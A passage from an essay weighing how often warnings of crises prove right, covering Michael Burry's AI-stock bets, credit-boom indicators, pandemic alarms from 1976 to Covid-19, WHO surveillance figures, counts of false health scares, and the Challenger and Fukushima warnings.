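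A bet on a crisis doesn't prove that the warner expects one, though people often assume it does. Burry's Palantir puts would make a profit at expiry only if the share fell below about $48, a drop of 74% from its September price. But if it fell to $30, they would return $20 for every $1.84 he paid, nearly eleven times the stake. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of that happening would have had good reason to buy them. Burry may well have thought a collapse was much more likely than that, but we can't tell that from the bet alone. An investor can also sell a put at a profit before it expires, even if the share never collapses.

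Burry's reasons are more informative because other people can check them. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Big Short’ investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* that Burry made this comparison in November 2025. Cisco made equipment for the early internet, and its shares crashed after 2000 even though the internet kept growing. Burry also thinks that big technology companies overstate their profits by overestimating how long AI chips will last. In *Michael Burry Says Nvidia Has Bigger Problems Than Jensen Huang*, Duprey (2026) explains that a company that spends $10 billion on chips and spreads the cost over six years records an expense of about $1.67 billion a year, but the true expense is about $3.33 billion a year if the chips last only three years. Burry estimates that companies will understate such costs by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Duprey notes that older chips can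 remain productive after newer ones arrive, in which case the longer schedules would be fair.

The fall in technology shares in October and November 2026 supports Burry's warning but does not settle whether it was right. By 25 November he was betting mostly on rising prices, though he called this temporary and planned to bet against Nvidia again if its shares neared $200. Werther (2026) reported in *Überraschung* on 1 December that Burry had largely closed his bets on falling prices. If AI shares recover, his critics will say that he was early again and got out in time. If they fall much further, people may remember him for predicting the crash, even though he had closed most of his bets on it.

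Share prices can fall without causing a systemic crisis. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, investors lost enormous sums, but the recession that followed was mild and there was no banking crisis. The 2008 crisis did far more damage because banks and households had borrowed so much to buy the assets that fell in value. The damage from a fall in AI shares would therefore depend partly on how much of the spending on data centres is borrowed and who would bear the losses.

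Burry was also not alone by then. In November 2025, RTÉ had already described a growing consensus that AI shares were in a bubble. A year later, Tiarsmith reported that bets against the main Nasdaq 100 fund were at their highest since 2023.

### Price rises and credit booms as alarms

Economists have used public data over many decades to test whether rapid growth in share prices and debt warns of a financial crisis. Their samples include booms that ended without a crisis, which a list of people famous for their warnings would leave out.

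*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) found 40 cases between 1926 and 2014 in which an American industry's shares rose by at least 100% in a short period. In 21 of them, a crash of more than 40% followed within two years. Advisor Perspectives (2017) gives the chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928 as 14%. The run-up therefore raised the odds of a crash from about 1:6 to slightly better than even, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. This signal, which needed no expert interpretation, was better than the best of Edison's indicators for currency crises.

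The 19 industries that did not crash show the risk of selling everything after a sharp rise. Health care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by more than 65% a year on average for three more years, according to The Irrelevant Investor. Greenwood and colleagues found that, because of cases like this, average returns after a run-up were not unusually low, so Fama was right about average returns. A regulator who cares about crashes should still treat a run-up as a warning, even though an investor who cares about average returns could reasonably ignore it.

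They also found that price volatility, trading volume, new share issuance and the pattern of the price rise all helped to predict which booms would crash. A warner who points to these signs may be right, but a forecaster could have obtained the same information directly.

Entire national stock markets seem safer than single industries. In *Bubble Investing* (2015), the Yale economist William Goetzmann studied large rises in national markets since the start of the twentieth century. After a market had doubled, the chance that it would give back all its gains was only about 10%, and the chance of a crash was only slightly higher than usual. A whole market contains many industries, which seldom all boom for the same reason. Goetzmann also used a stricter test, because a market that has doubled must fall by half to lose its gains. The two results are fairly consistent, but the starting estimate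 for AI depends heavily on the choice of comparison. Someone who thinks of AI as one industry will start with about a 50% chance of a crash, much higher than someone who thinks of the whole stock market.

Neither study is about banking crises. The most useful evidence on those is *Predictable Financial Crises*, by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen, which covers 42 countries since 1950. It looks at periods when debt and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years, pairing business debt with share prices and household debt with home prices. After such periods, the chance of a financial crisis within three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither debt nor prices had grown unusually fast.

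Still, about 60% of the booms did not lead to a crisis within three years. Many of the crises in such data also happened in 2007 and 2008 and had partly the same causes, so they provide less independent evidence than the number of countries suggests. Even so, a 40% chance of a crisis is far too high for a central bank to ignore, and it contradicts the claim that financial crises always come without warning.

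### What a lone warning adds to the indicators

The twelve analysts who foresaw 2008 worried mostly about fast growth in debt and house prices, which is almost exactly what the joint-boom indicator measures. A warning that only repeats this evidence leaves the chance of a crisis at about 40%.

A warning can change the estimate if it adds evidence beyond whether there is a credit boom. If a warner is twice as likely to speak up during a boom when a crisis is coming as when it isn't, the warning raises the chance of a crisis from 40% to 57%. If there is no boom and the warner is three times as likely to speak up when a crisis is coming, the chance rises from 7% to about 18%. Warnings outside a boom deserve some extra suspicion, though, because some come from permanent pessimists.

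Few warners have added much about timing. Burry waited two years for his first great success, and Godley waited about seven for his. Harrison named the right few months, but only once so far. Some have added detail missing from national statistics. Burry read the legal documents behind individual mortgage bonds and saw how poor the loans were. Rajan explained why fund managers were taking risks that their annual results would not show. Both kinds of evidence could have helped an official who already knew that debt and house prices were growing fast.

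Burry's claim about AI chips is also of this kind. It doesn't depend on how far share prices have risen, and an analyst could check it without trusting his record, by looking at how much companies still earn from chips that are four or five years old and what those chips sell for second-hand. If old chips have lost most of their value, reported profits are too high and the chance of a crash is greater than the price rise alone would suggest. If they are still earning well, a forecaster should go back to the base rate for booms, which is still high enough to be worrying.

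## How often warnings of pandemics came true

Most specialists in infectious disease have made the safe prediction that a pandemic will come some day. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people. At the rate used earlier, four influenza pandemics a century, the chance of at least one in any 50 years is 87%. That chance is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't help anyone judge the risk next year. Predicting that a particular outbreak will become a pandemic is much riskier for the forecaster, who can be proved wrong within a year or two.

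People sometimes make the safe prediction of another pandemic more specific by claiming that one is overdue. In 1976 many specialists believed in an 11-year cycle, because epidemics had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Harvey Fineberg, a health policy scholar who studied that year's events, explains in *Swine flu of 1976* (Bulletin of the World Health Organization, 2009) that major influenza pandemics come only about three times a century. Scientists therefore have few observations and plenty of time to overinterpret each one. The cycle turned out to have no predictive value. A mild pandemic came in 1977, mostly among people under 25, and the next did not come until 2009.

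*Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a July 2005 *New York Times* editorial suggesting that, 37 years after the last pandemic, "we may be due for another". If pandemics strike at random, a long gap does not make the next one more likely. A pandemic did come four years later, but from a different virus than the one causing alarm in 2005.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

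Influenza broke out in January 1976 at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Most of the sick recruits had that winter's usual strain, but a few had a swine virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one of those few died. Blood tests showed that more than 200 recruits had caught the swine virus from one another. Hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies against it. According to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, every earlier new influenza strain that scientists knew of had caused a major epidemic.

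The most confident warning came from Edwin Kilbourne, an eminent virologist. In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne (2006) recalls warning in the *New York Times* on 13 February that a pandemic might be imminent. He learned the same day that samples of the Fort Dix virus were on their way to his laboratory. His article relied on the supposed 11-year cycle.

Other experts were worried but less certain. On 10 March the vaccine advisers of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, met to discuss the virus. *Sencer Decides* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reports that Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely, while most of the others put the chance between 2% and 20% but did not tell one another their figures. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. *Reflections*, a later chapter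 of the same book, describes Sencer and the assistant health secretary as proud of refusing to give a number. President Gerald Ford therefore had to decide without knowing that most of the advisers thought a pandemic unlikely.

In the 1976 swine flu case, most experts raised the alarm, and the lone dissenters wanted to wait. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, asked what evidence would lead the government to stockpile the vaccine instead of injecting it, but nobody answered. The scientists whom Ford consulted on 24 March voted unanimously to go ahead, and Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. In April, Martin Goldfield, the New Jersey official whose laboratory had first examined the virus, challenged mass vaccination, and the evening news broadcast his dissent, according to the book's *Swine Flu Chronology January 1976–March 1977*. WHO recommended "wait and see", according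 to *WHO Knows Best* (Dehner, 2010).

The pandemic never came. About 45 million people, a fifth of the population, received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare illness that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* estimates about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be 450 in all. More than 30 of the people who developed the illness died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*. A federal audit, GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program*, counted almost 4,000 claims for injury, death or other damage. Hansen and Tickner put the compensation at $83 million and the total legal cost at roughly $100 million, on top of about $124 million for the programme itself.

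Hansen and Tickner consider this one of the few genuine false alarms among the 88 alleged ones they examined. But the outcome doesn't show that the advisers misjudged the odds, because a quiet winter was the most likely result if the chance of a pandemic was 10%. It counts more heavily against Kilbourne. If "very likely" meant 80%, a winter without a pandemic was 4.5 times as probable under the other advisers' 10% estimate as under his.

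The decision can also be tested against the cost threshold described earlier. According to Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 pandemic cost the US economy $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic cost it $7 billion. If vaccination had prevented half of such a loss, the planned $137 million budget would have been worthwhile at a pandemic probability above 4% to 7%. Including the legal costs raises that threshold to about 6% to 11%. Both ranges lie within the advisers' private estimates, so a probability from the advisers would have been useful to Ford.

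The Guillain-Barré deaths do little to change this. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans, so even a 2% chance of preventing half as many deaths would have saved 330 lives on average. But the Guillain-Barré deaths do strengthen the case for Alexander's alternative. Manufacturers had to start at once because they needed a supply of fertilised eggs, but the injections could have waited for a second outbreak. Meanwhile, two studies had suggested that the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms.

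Sencer's staff had rejected waiting because a vaccine takes two weeks to give immunity, and in that time influenza can spread through a whole city. But Neustadt and Fineberg report that some sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months if the virus had returned. Thirty years later Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination. Waiting was also risky, but the government never compared its risks with those of vaccinating immediately.

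### Bird flu in 2005

In the two years to autumn 2005, a bird flu virus called H5N1 infected about 120 people in South-East Asia and killed about half of them. Nearly all had caught it from poultry. Scientists feared that a mutation, or mixing with human influenza, would let it spread easily between people.

Prominent experts and officials issued the warnings, but their estimates of the death toll differed enormously. David Nabarro, the United Nations' influenza coordinator, said in September that a pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people. WHO quickly clarified that its own estimate was 2 million to 7.4 million. Michael Osterholm, an American epidemiologist, had estimated 180 million to 360 million by applying the 1918 death rate to the modern population.

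All these figures were estimates of how many people would die if a pandemic came. They didn't include the chance of one coming, and a listener who confused the two could easily mistake a possibility for a forecast. Robert Webster, a leading expert on bird flu, was unusual in giving odds. In 2006 he put the chance that H5N1 would become able to spread between people at about even, though he set no deadline.

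Kilbourne, the most confident warner of 1976, had doubts about the threat from bird flu. In 2006 he pointed out that influenza viruses have 16 known types of the surface protein behind the "H" in their names, but only types 1, 2 and 3 were known to have caused pandemics, and he asked whether people could therefore worry less. He still wanted laboratories to prepare vaccine strains for all 16 types, since nobody could predict which would cause the next pandemic.

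H5N1 had not caused a pandemic by late 2026. It has infected about 1,000 people since 2003, and nearly half of them died. If the chance of a pandemic had been 10% a year, the chance of going those 23 years without one would have been only 9%. At 3% a year, it would have been about 50%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view, in 2005, that a pandemic was imminent, but much weaker evidence against the view that H5N1 was a small continuing danger.

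The virus has also changed, which makes the quiet years a weaker guide to the future. In 2024 it began spreading among American dairy cows, and about 70 people in the United States, mostly farm workers, caught it that year or the next. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) listed an H5N1 signal from South-East Asia and a mass death of seals in the Western Pacific region for a single week in June 2026. Spread among mammals gives the virus more chances to adapt to people, though it may not adapt.

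The preparations of 2005 were also useful. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion for pandemic preparedness that November, and the money that followed helped pay for vaccine production and antiviral drugs. According to Fineberg, the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the concern over bird flu improved monitoring and international cooperation before the next influenza pandemic.

### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

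That pandemic began in Mexico in the spring of 2009, with a new H1N1 virus that came from pigs. On 29 April WHO raised its alert to the level that meant a pandemic was imminent, and it declared one in June. The April warning proved right about global spread within six weeks.

Many people nevertheless remember it as a false alarm. That summer, when WHO had counted 52,160 confirmed cases and 231 deaths, History News Network's *The First Swine Flu Epidemic* reported that the public already suspected an overreaction. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, called it a "false pandemic", and a report to the Council of Europe in 2010 accused WHO of causing needless fear. Critics also pointed out that some of the experts behind WHO's influenza guidance had received money from drug companies.

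Much of the dispute was about the meaning of "pandemic". *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that whether a disease is a pandemic depends on how far it spreads, not on how deadly it is. Many people assumed that the word also meant the disease was very deadly. In June 2009 Fineberg criticised WHO's alert scale for reflecting only how likely a pandemic was, not how severe it would be. An independent review he later chaired found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions, but it faulted WHO for having no useful measure of severity.

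The 2009 influenza pandemic killed roughly 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, according to later estimates, far more than laboratories had confirmed. Ordinary influenza kills a similar number each year, 250,000 to 500,000 according to figures that Hansen and Tickner cite. But ordinary influenza mostly kills the elderly, while about 80% of the people who died in the pandemic were under 65. Someone who had warned that a new influenza virus would spread worldwide deserves full credit, unless they also predicted a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918.

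The episode also showed the risk of waiting, which Sencer's staff had worried about in 1976. Scientists identified the virus in April, but producing and testing a vaccine took months, a delay that could have been disastrous with a deadlier virus. In Taiwan, vaccination began on 1 November, at the peak of the pandemic, according to *Safety of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Taiwan*.

### The first warnings of Covid-19

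Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in the Chinese city of Wuhan, is often described as the only person who warned of Covid-19. On 30 December 2019 he told former classmates in a private chat that seven people connected with a seafood market had SARS, and asked them to warn their families. He soon corrected the diagnosis to a coronavirus whose exact type was still unknown. Screenshots of the chat circulated, and on 3 January police made him sign a statement saying he had spread false rumours. He caught the virus and died on 7 February.

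Li was one of several doctors who shared warnings. A colleague, Ai Fen, had circulated the laboratory report he relied on, and another doctor, Zhang Jixian, had reported suspicious cases to the authorities days earlier. Li's message used a test result to describe something that had already happened, rather than predicting a pandemic. Such evidence deserves far more weight than an opinion about the future, whoever passes it on.

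The warning also got through quite fast. ProMED, an email service that circulates outbreak reports, picked up leaked notices from Wuhan's health authorities on 30 December. WHO's monitors saw the news the next day and asked China for details on 1 January. The longer delay came afterwards. On 14 January WHO repeated a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the virus spread between people, and Chinese officials did not confirm human-to-human spread until 20 January.

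Several outsiders then gave warnings before most officials outside China did. On 26 January, when WHO had counted about 2,000 cases, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Nassim Taleb published a short note calling for drastic limits on travel. They applied the argument about ruin that Taleb had earlier used against genetically modified crops. On 28 January, the former American officials Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb called for urgent preparations to prevent an American epidemic. These people were early but not alone, because epidemiologists in London and Hong Kong were by then also warning that the outbreak was much larger than the official count.

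Their reasoning was easy to check. If 2,000 cases double every week, they pass a million in nine weeks. Confirmed cases did pass a million at the start of April, although growth had been far from steady. The consensus was slower to recognise the threat. On 20 February, superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that confirmed cases would exceed 200,000 a month later, which they did. The forecasters were probably right to expect most outbreaks to fade, but they gave too little weight to the evidence that this one was different.

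Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist in Seattle, led a team that had been collecting nasal swabs for a study of influenza. The team asked to test the swabs for the new virus, but federal officials refused because the laboratory lacked the right certification and the volunteers had not agreed to this use. The team tested the swabs anyway on 25 February and soon found the virus in a local teenager who had not travelled, so it was evidently spreading unnoticed in the community. Officials then told the team to stop testing.

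People who remember only these warnings will overestimate how often such warnings are right. Between 2009 and 2024, WHO declared eight international health emergencies, including two for Ebola, two for mpox and one for Zika. Only the H1N1 influenza of 2009 and Covid-19 are generally called pandemics. An outsider who predicted a pandemic each time would have been right two times out of eight, even though WHO had already excluded thousands of smaller outbreaks. WHO was not necessarily wrong in the other six cases, because an emergency declaration is not a forecast of a pandemic.

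### How many alarms surveillance systems check

Nobody keeps a list of every person who has warned of a pandemic. Disease surveillance provides a partial substitute, because the organisations that run it count the alarms that come to nothing. WHO's software continually collects news stories, online posts and official notices that might point to a health threat. In the week of 15 to 21 June 2026 the numbers were:

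| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Raw signals screened | about 666,000 |
| Signals selected for detailed assessment | 36, of which 33 were distinct |
| Signals escalated for action | 23 |
| New events verified | 4 |

WHO does not report whether the four verified events came from the 23 escalated signals. Some of the events may have surfaced in earlier weeks, so it would be wrong to conclude that four in 23 alarms proved true. Dividing four by 666,000 would be even more misleading, because many raw signals are repeated or irrelevant items that nobody meant as warnings.

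The proportions also depend on what WHO counts. Fitzner (2025), in *Data for Global Pandemic and Epidemic Intelligence*, gives monthly figures of 9 million items retrieved, 60,000 signals scanned, about 1,000 relevant signals, 40 highlighted events and 35 newly verified ones. In both sets of figures, though, WHO discards nearly everything at the stage that takes the least effort and examines only a few dozen reports closely.

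*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how often outbreak alerts prove true. This meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones, covers 34 articles on outbreak warning systems. On average, 36% of alerts were true, with a 95% confidence interval of 14% to 66%. Leaving out one result, from a Yemeni system in which health workers reported by text message, lowers the average to 26%. Results for individual systems ranged from 6% to 95%, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

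Zhang also reports that only about 6% to 7% of alerts were true in systems for Ebola and influenza. The Ebola figure, 5.6%, comes from one study of a scheme in Sierra Leone that relied on reports from local communities. The influenza figure appears to come from a Ghanaian study for which Zhang lists a "positive rate" of 7.4%. That may be the share of tested patients who had influenza rather than the share of alerts that proved true. Neither result should serve as a general rate for its disease.

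These percentages are only a rough guide to the accuracy of human warners. A "true" alert usually means a local outbreak was real, and almost no local outbreaks become pandemics, so the share of pandemic warnings that come true should be far lower than 36%. An automated system also applies the same rule every day and records every alert, whereas people choose when to speak, and others tend to forget the warnings that were wrong. But a person can explain an alarm, as Li could by pointing to a laboratory report, and can notice something no programmer anticipated. Several of the systems in Zhang's study also depend on human reporters, so the comparison is not purely between people and machines.

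### What cheap checking makes possible

A warning system can be worthwhile despite thousands of false alarms if checking them costs little. Software discards most signals, analysts read the rest, and only a few justify a call to a health ministry or a visit by investigators. At 23 a week, WHO would escalate about 1,200 signals a year. If following up each one cost $50,000, the total would be $60 million a year. The International Monetary Fund estimated that Covid-19 would cost the world economy more than $12.5 trillion by 2024. If a pandemic on that scale came once in 50 years, the checks would pay for themselves if they reduced the loss by one part in 4,000.

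Checking a warning also makes it less important to decide in advance whom to believe. Health officials did not need to know whether Li was a careful doctor or a nervous one, because a second laboratory could test the same patients. Officials also do not have to choose between ignoring a report and vaccinating a whole country, which is roughly the choice Sencer presented in 1976.

Confirming that an outbreak is real does not show how far it will spread. A WHO bulletin from June 2026 covered two confirmed outbreaks that developed very differently. A hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship had caused 13 cases and three deaths, with no known spread after the passengers left, and health workers were still following about 50 contacts. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ebola had reached 1,094 confirmed cases. By 11 November, the Congolese total was 11,197 cases and 5,471 deaths, according to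 WHO's *Alert and response* (2026). Officials who had dismissed both outbreaks because most fade would have been right about the hantavirus but badly wrong about Ebola.

But the checks can fail. The finding that WHO repeated on 14 January 2020 was reassuring partly because investigators had not yet looked hard enough for spread between people. Police in Wuhan discouraged doctors from passing on what they knew, and regulations in Seattle delayed a test that took Chu's team very little time. In June 2026, WHO did not know how large the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo was because of staff shortages, problems with laboratory testing and a lack of security. Some areas were only then reporting patients who had fallen ill in early May.

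## How often warnings about technology and the environment came true

Disease surveillance systems record alarms as they arrive, but nobody does this for warnings about chemicals, machines or pollution. Estimates of how many came true therefore depend on lists that researchers compiled afterwards, and two of these lists give very different results. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged 13 of 31 American health warnings (42%) to be false. Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases of allegedly needless regulation and agreed that only four (under 5%) were.

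### Why one count found 42% and another under 5%

Mazur took the warnings from *Technology and Social Shock* (1977), Edward Lawless's account of more than 40 episodes, mostly from 1948 to 1971, in which news about a technology alarmed the American public. Mazur dropped the cases that did not threaten human health, such as a disease of maize and a quarrel over whether an antique statue was genuine. The remaining 31 included warnings about thalidomide, asbestos, fluoridated water and mercury in tuna. Mazur judged each warning by later science, and generally accepted the position of bodies like the National Academy of Sciences even when a few experts disagreed.

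Hansen and Tickner instead collected cases that critics had already called overreactions. They accepted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if the authorities had taken measures against the risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. They sorted the 88 cases like this:

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
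| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| The authorities never regulated it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Besides the warning label on saccharin, the false positives were the 1976 swine flu programme, the long American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case Southern leaf corn blight ruined the harvest again.

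Mazur's 42% is the share of public warnings that proved wrong, while Hansen and Tickner's figure is the share of complaints about regulation that they could confirm. If a warning was false but no government acted on it, Mazur would count it as a false alarm and Hansen and Tickner would not. They also left many more cases undecided than Mazur did. In 1959 Americans stopped buying cranberries because some contained traces of a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. A review of Mazur's book in Resources calls the scare a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner consider the evidence unsettled. They cite Mazur for seven of their 88 cases, including the cranberries, and accept none of them as a false positive.

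Hansen and Tickner's share of false warnings is much closer to Mazur's if their cases are counted more as Mazur counted his. They list 28 real risks, four false positives and 11 alarms that led to no regulation. If all 11 were false, 15 of the 43 warnings (35%) were false. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

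Both lists leave out a great deal. Lawless's team chose about 45 episodes from more than 200 without strict rules, and considered only warnings that had become news. Hansen and Tickner's list includes only cases that somebody had complained about. Hansen and Tickner conclude that needless regulation is much rarer than failure to regulate in time, but they did not count such failures. Better evidence for their conclusion is that the European Environment Agency had earlier asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones.

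Neither list consists of lone warnings. Some of the warnings had wide scientific support from the start, and neither list would include a warning that stayed inside a company.

The results also depend on who judges the cases. The count of 88 first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. In a reply, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that they had labelled many uncertain risks as real. For instance, Cox argued that they had treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. If so, some of the 28 risks they classed as real could be false positives.

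At the opposite extreme, Green (2011), who argues that the alarm over man-made warming is mistaken, compared it in *The Global Warming Alarm* with 26 earlier environmental alarms and judged that none of their forecasts had been accurate. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked the two cases he knew something about. One was the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer. Green had marked this forecast as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saved lives. Gelman, a statistician who had worked on radon, understood that it caused several thousand cancers a year in the United States, and Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk.

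Mazur's 42% is probably the most useful of these figures, because Lawless had chosen the cases for another purpose, long before Mazur judged them. But it covers only well-publicised American health scares, so it should not serve as a base rate for warnings of systemic crises.

### Mazur's marks of a true warning

Mazur also asked whether true warnings had differed from false ones at the start. The clearest difference was the source. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when no other health scare was in the news. The amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

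Two of the cases show the difference in sources. Shoe shops once used X-ray machines to check how shoes fitted. The scientists who warned about the machines had no quarrel with the shoe trade and relied on accepted evidence that radiation causes cancer. Early warnings about fluoridation came from political activists in Wisconsin, who objected to "rat poison" in the water.

Thirty-one cases are barely enough to support the finding about sources. Suppose that scientists gave 15 of the warnings and were right about 12, while everyone else was right about 6 of the other 16. These numbers are invented, but they fit Mazur's total of 18 true warnings and the gap between the sources. If the source made no difference to accuracy, a gap at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. In this example, 67% of the true warnings and 23% of the false ones would come from scientists, so a scientific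 source would have a likelihood ratio of 2.9.

Small changes in judgment would weaken the result. If the scientists had been right about 11 and the others about 7, chance alone would produce such a gap about 10% of the time. With scores of 10 and 8, the figure would be 28%. Mazur also tested four possible marks, which raised the chance that one would seem to work by luck.

Mazur used the views of established scientific bodies to decide which warnings were true, then found that warnings from established scientists were usually true. If those bodies shared a mistake, this method would count a lone outsider who was right as wrong. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) was right that the pesticide DDT harmed wildlife, yet it had neither of the signs that helped identify true warnings. Carson wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book came soon after the cranberry and thalidomide scares.

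### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

The press did not learn of Roger Boisjoly's warning about the space shuttle until after the accident he had predicted. Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between the boosters' segments against burning gas. On an earlier flight, the main ring in another joint, near the nozzle, had failed to seal, and gas had eroded the backup ring.

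On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly sent Thiokol's vice president of engineering a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces. He called it a "jump ball" whether a joint between segments would hold if the same thing happened there, and said failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". His boss stamped the memo "company private", and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the official investigators.

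On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly and his colleagues argued that cold would stiffen the rings. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F, the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's managers overruled them. The joints were at about 31°F the next morning, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven crew members. Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him for giving the memo to the investigators, and he had to leave the company, according to Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009).

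Other engineers had objected to the joint for years, though Boisjoly is often remembered as a lone warner. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem to a 1977 test in which pressure made the joint open slightly instead of closing. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that year that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He also drafted memos in 1978 and 1979, which his superior signed. The first warned of "catastrophic failure", and the Commission found no reply to the second. In December 1982 NASA accepted that the backup ring might not work, and three months later it waived its own rule requiring a backup.

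For a long time these warnings looked wrong. The shuttle landed safely after all 24 flights before Challenger's last launch, including five launched after Boisjoly's memo. Engineers must also have worried about other parts that never failed. The Commission's history of the accident covers only the joint, so it does not show how many such warnings there were. But the official who approved the 1983 waiver recalled that the booster had seemed "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

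If engineers had made one equally serious objection about some part of the shuttle before each of the 25 flights, only 4% of the objections would have come before a disaster. Avoiding a 4% chance of losing a shuttle that cost about $1.7 billion to replace was still worth $68 million, without counting the crew. Waiting for a warmer day would have cost far less than that, though grounding the fleet for two years after every objection would have ended the programme.

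Damage to the rings was a poor warning sign by itself. The Commission's table lists erosion or escaping gas on 12 of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters could be inspected, and all 12 landed safely. Managers gradually accepted the damage as normal.

Temperature was more informative. From February 1984 NASA tested the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which probably made damage more common, so the fairest comparison uses only the 15 flights from then on. The four coldest, with joints at 53°F to 63°F, all had damage or signs of heat in the joints between segments, the type of joint that failed on Challenger. Only two of the other 11 did. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 1% chance that the six affected flights included all four of the coldest.

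The discussion on the evening before the launch focused on the flights with damage. One had launched at 75°F, so cold did not seem to matter much. Leaving out the undamaged flights, nearly all of which were warm, was another form of selection bias, and it hid the link between cold and damage.

### The tsunami warnings before Fukushima

The people who warned about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant could compare the height of a possible wave with the height of the site. In 2002 a Japanese government committee estimated a 20% chance that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami would strike somewhere along the Japan Trench, off the Pacific coast, within 30 years. The chance for any particular stretch of the trench was about 6%. In 2008 engineers working for the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), calculated that such an earthquake could cause waves of up to 15.7 metres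 at the site. TEPCO had prepared the plant for waves of 5.7 metres, and its reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the sea.

TEPCO's managers asked a civil engineering society to study the question further. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told a regulatory panel that sediments showed how far inland a tsunami had come in 869, but TEPCO did not strengthen the plant's defences. In March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the backup power systems, and three reactors melted down.

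The cost threshold supports acting on the 2002 estimate. The accident has cost more than ¥20 trillion, so a 6% chance of it amounts to an expected loss of more than ¥1.2 trillion. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen, which would have been a good investment if the wall had a one in ten chance of preventing the accident.

However, Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that a wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have prevented the disaster, because the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. Watertight doors or backup generators on higher ground would have depended less on the details of the forecast. At Tokai, further down the coast, another company had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres in response to a new tsunami estimate. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres. Water got in where the work was unfinished and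 flooded one pump, but the others kept running and the plant cooled down safely.

Japanese seismologists have also given warnings that did not come true. In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi warned that a great earthquake could strike the Tokai region at any time. The government passed a special law and spent decades watching the area for signs of an imminent earthquake. It had not come by 2017, when the government gave up trying to predict it. Meanwhile, destructive earthquakes had struck Kobe and the north-east. Ishibashi had good geological reasons to expect an earthquake eventually, but he could not tell from them when it would happen. In 1997 he also warned that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster, so ignoring him because of the Tokai warning would have been a mistake.

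### Ehrlich's famine forecasts

Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million in that decade, in countries such as Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia. The world's population has more than doubled since the book appeared, and food production has grown faster.

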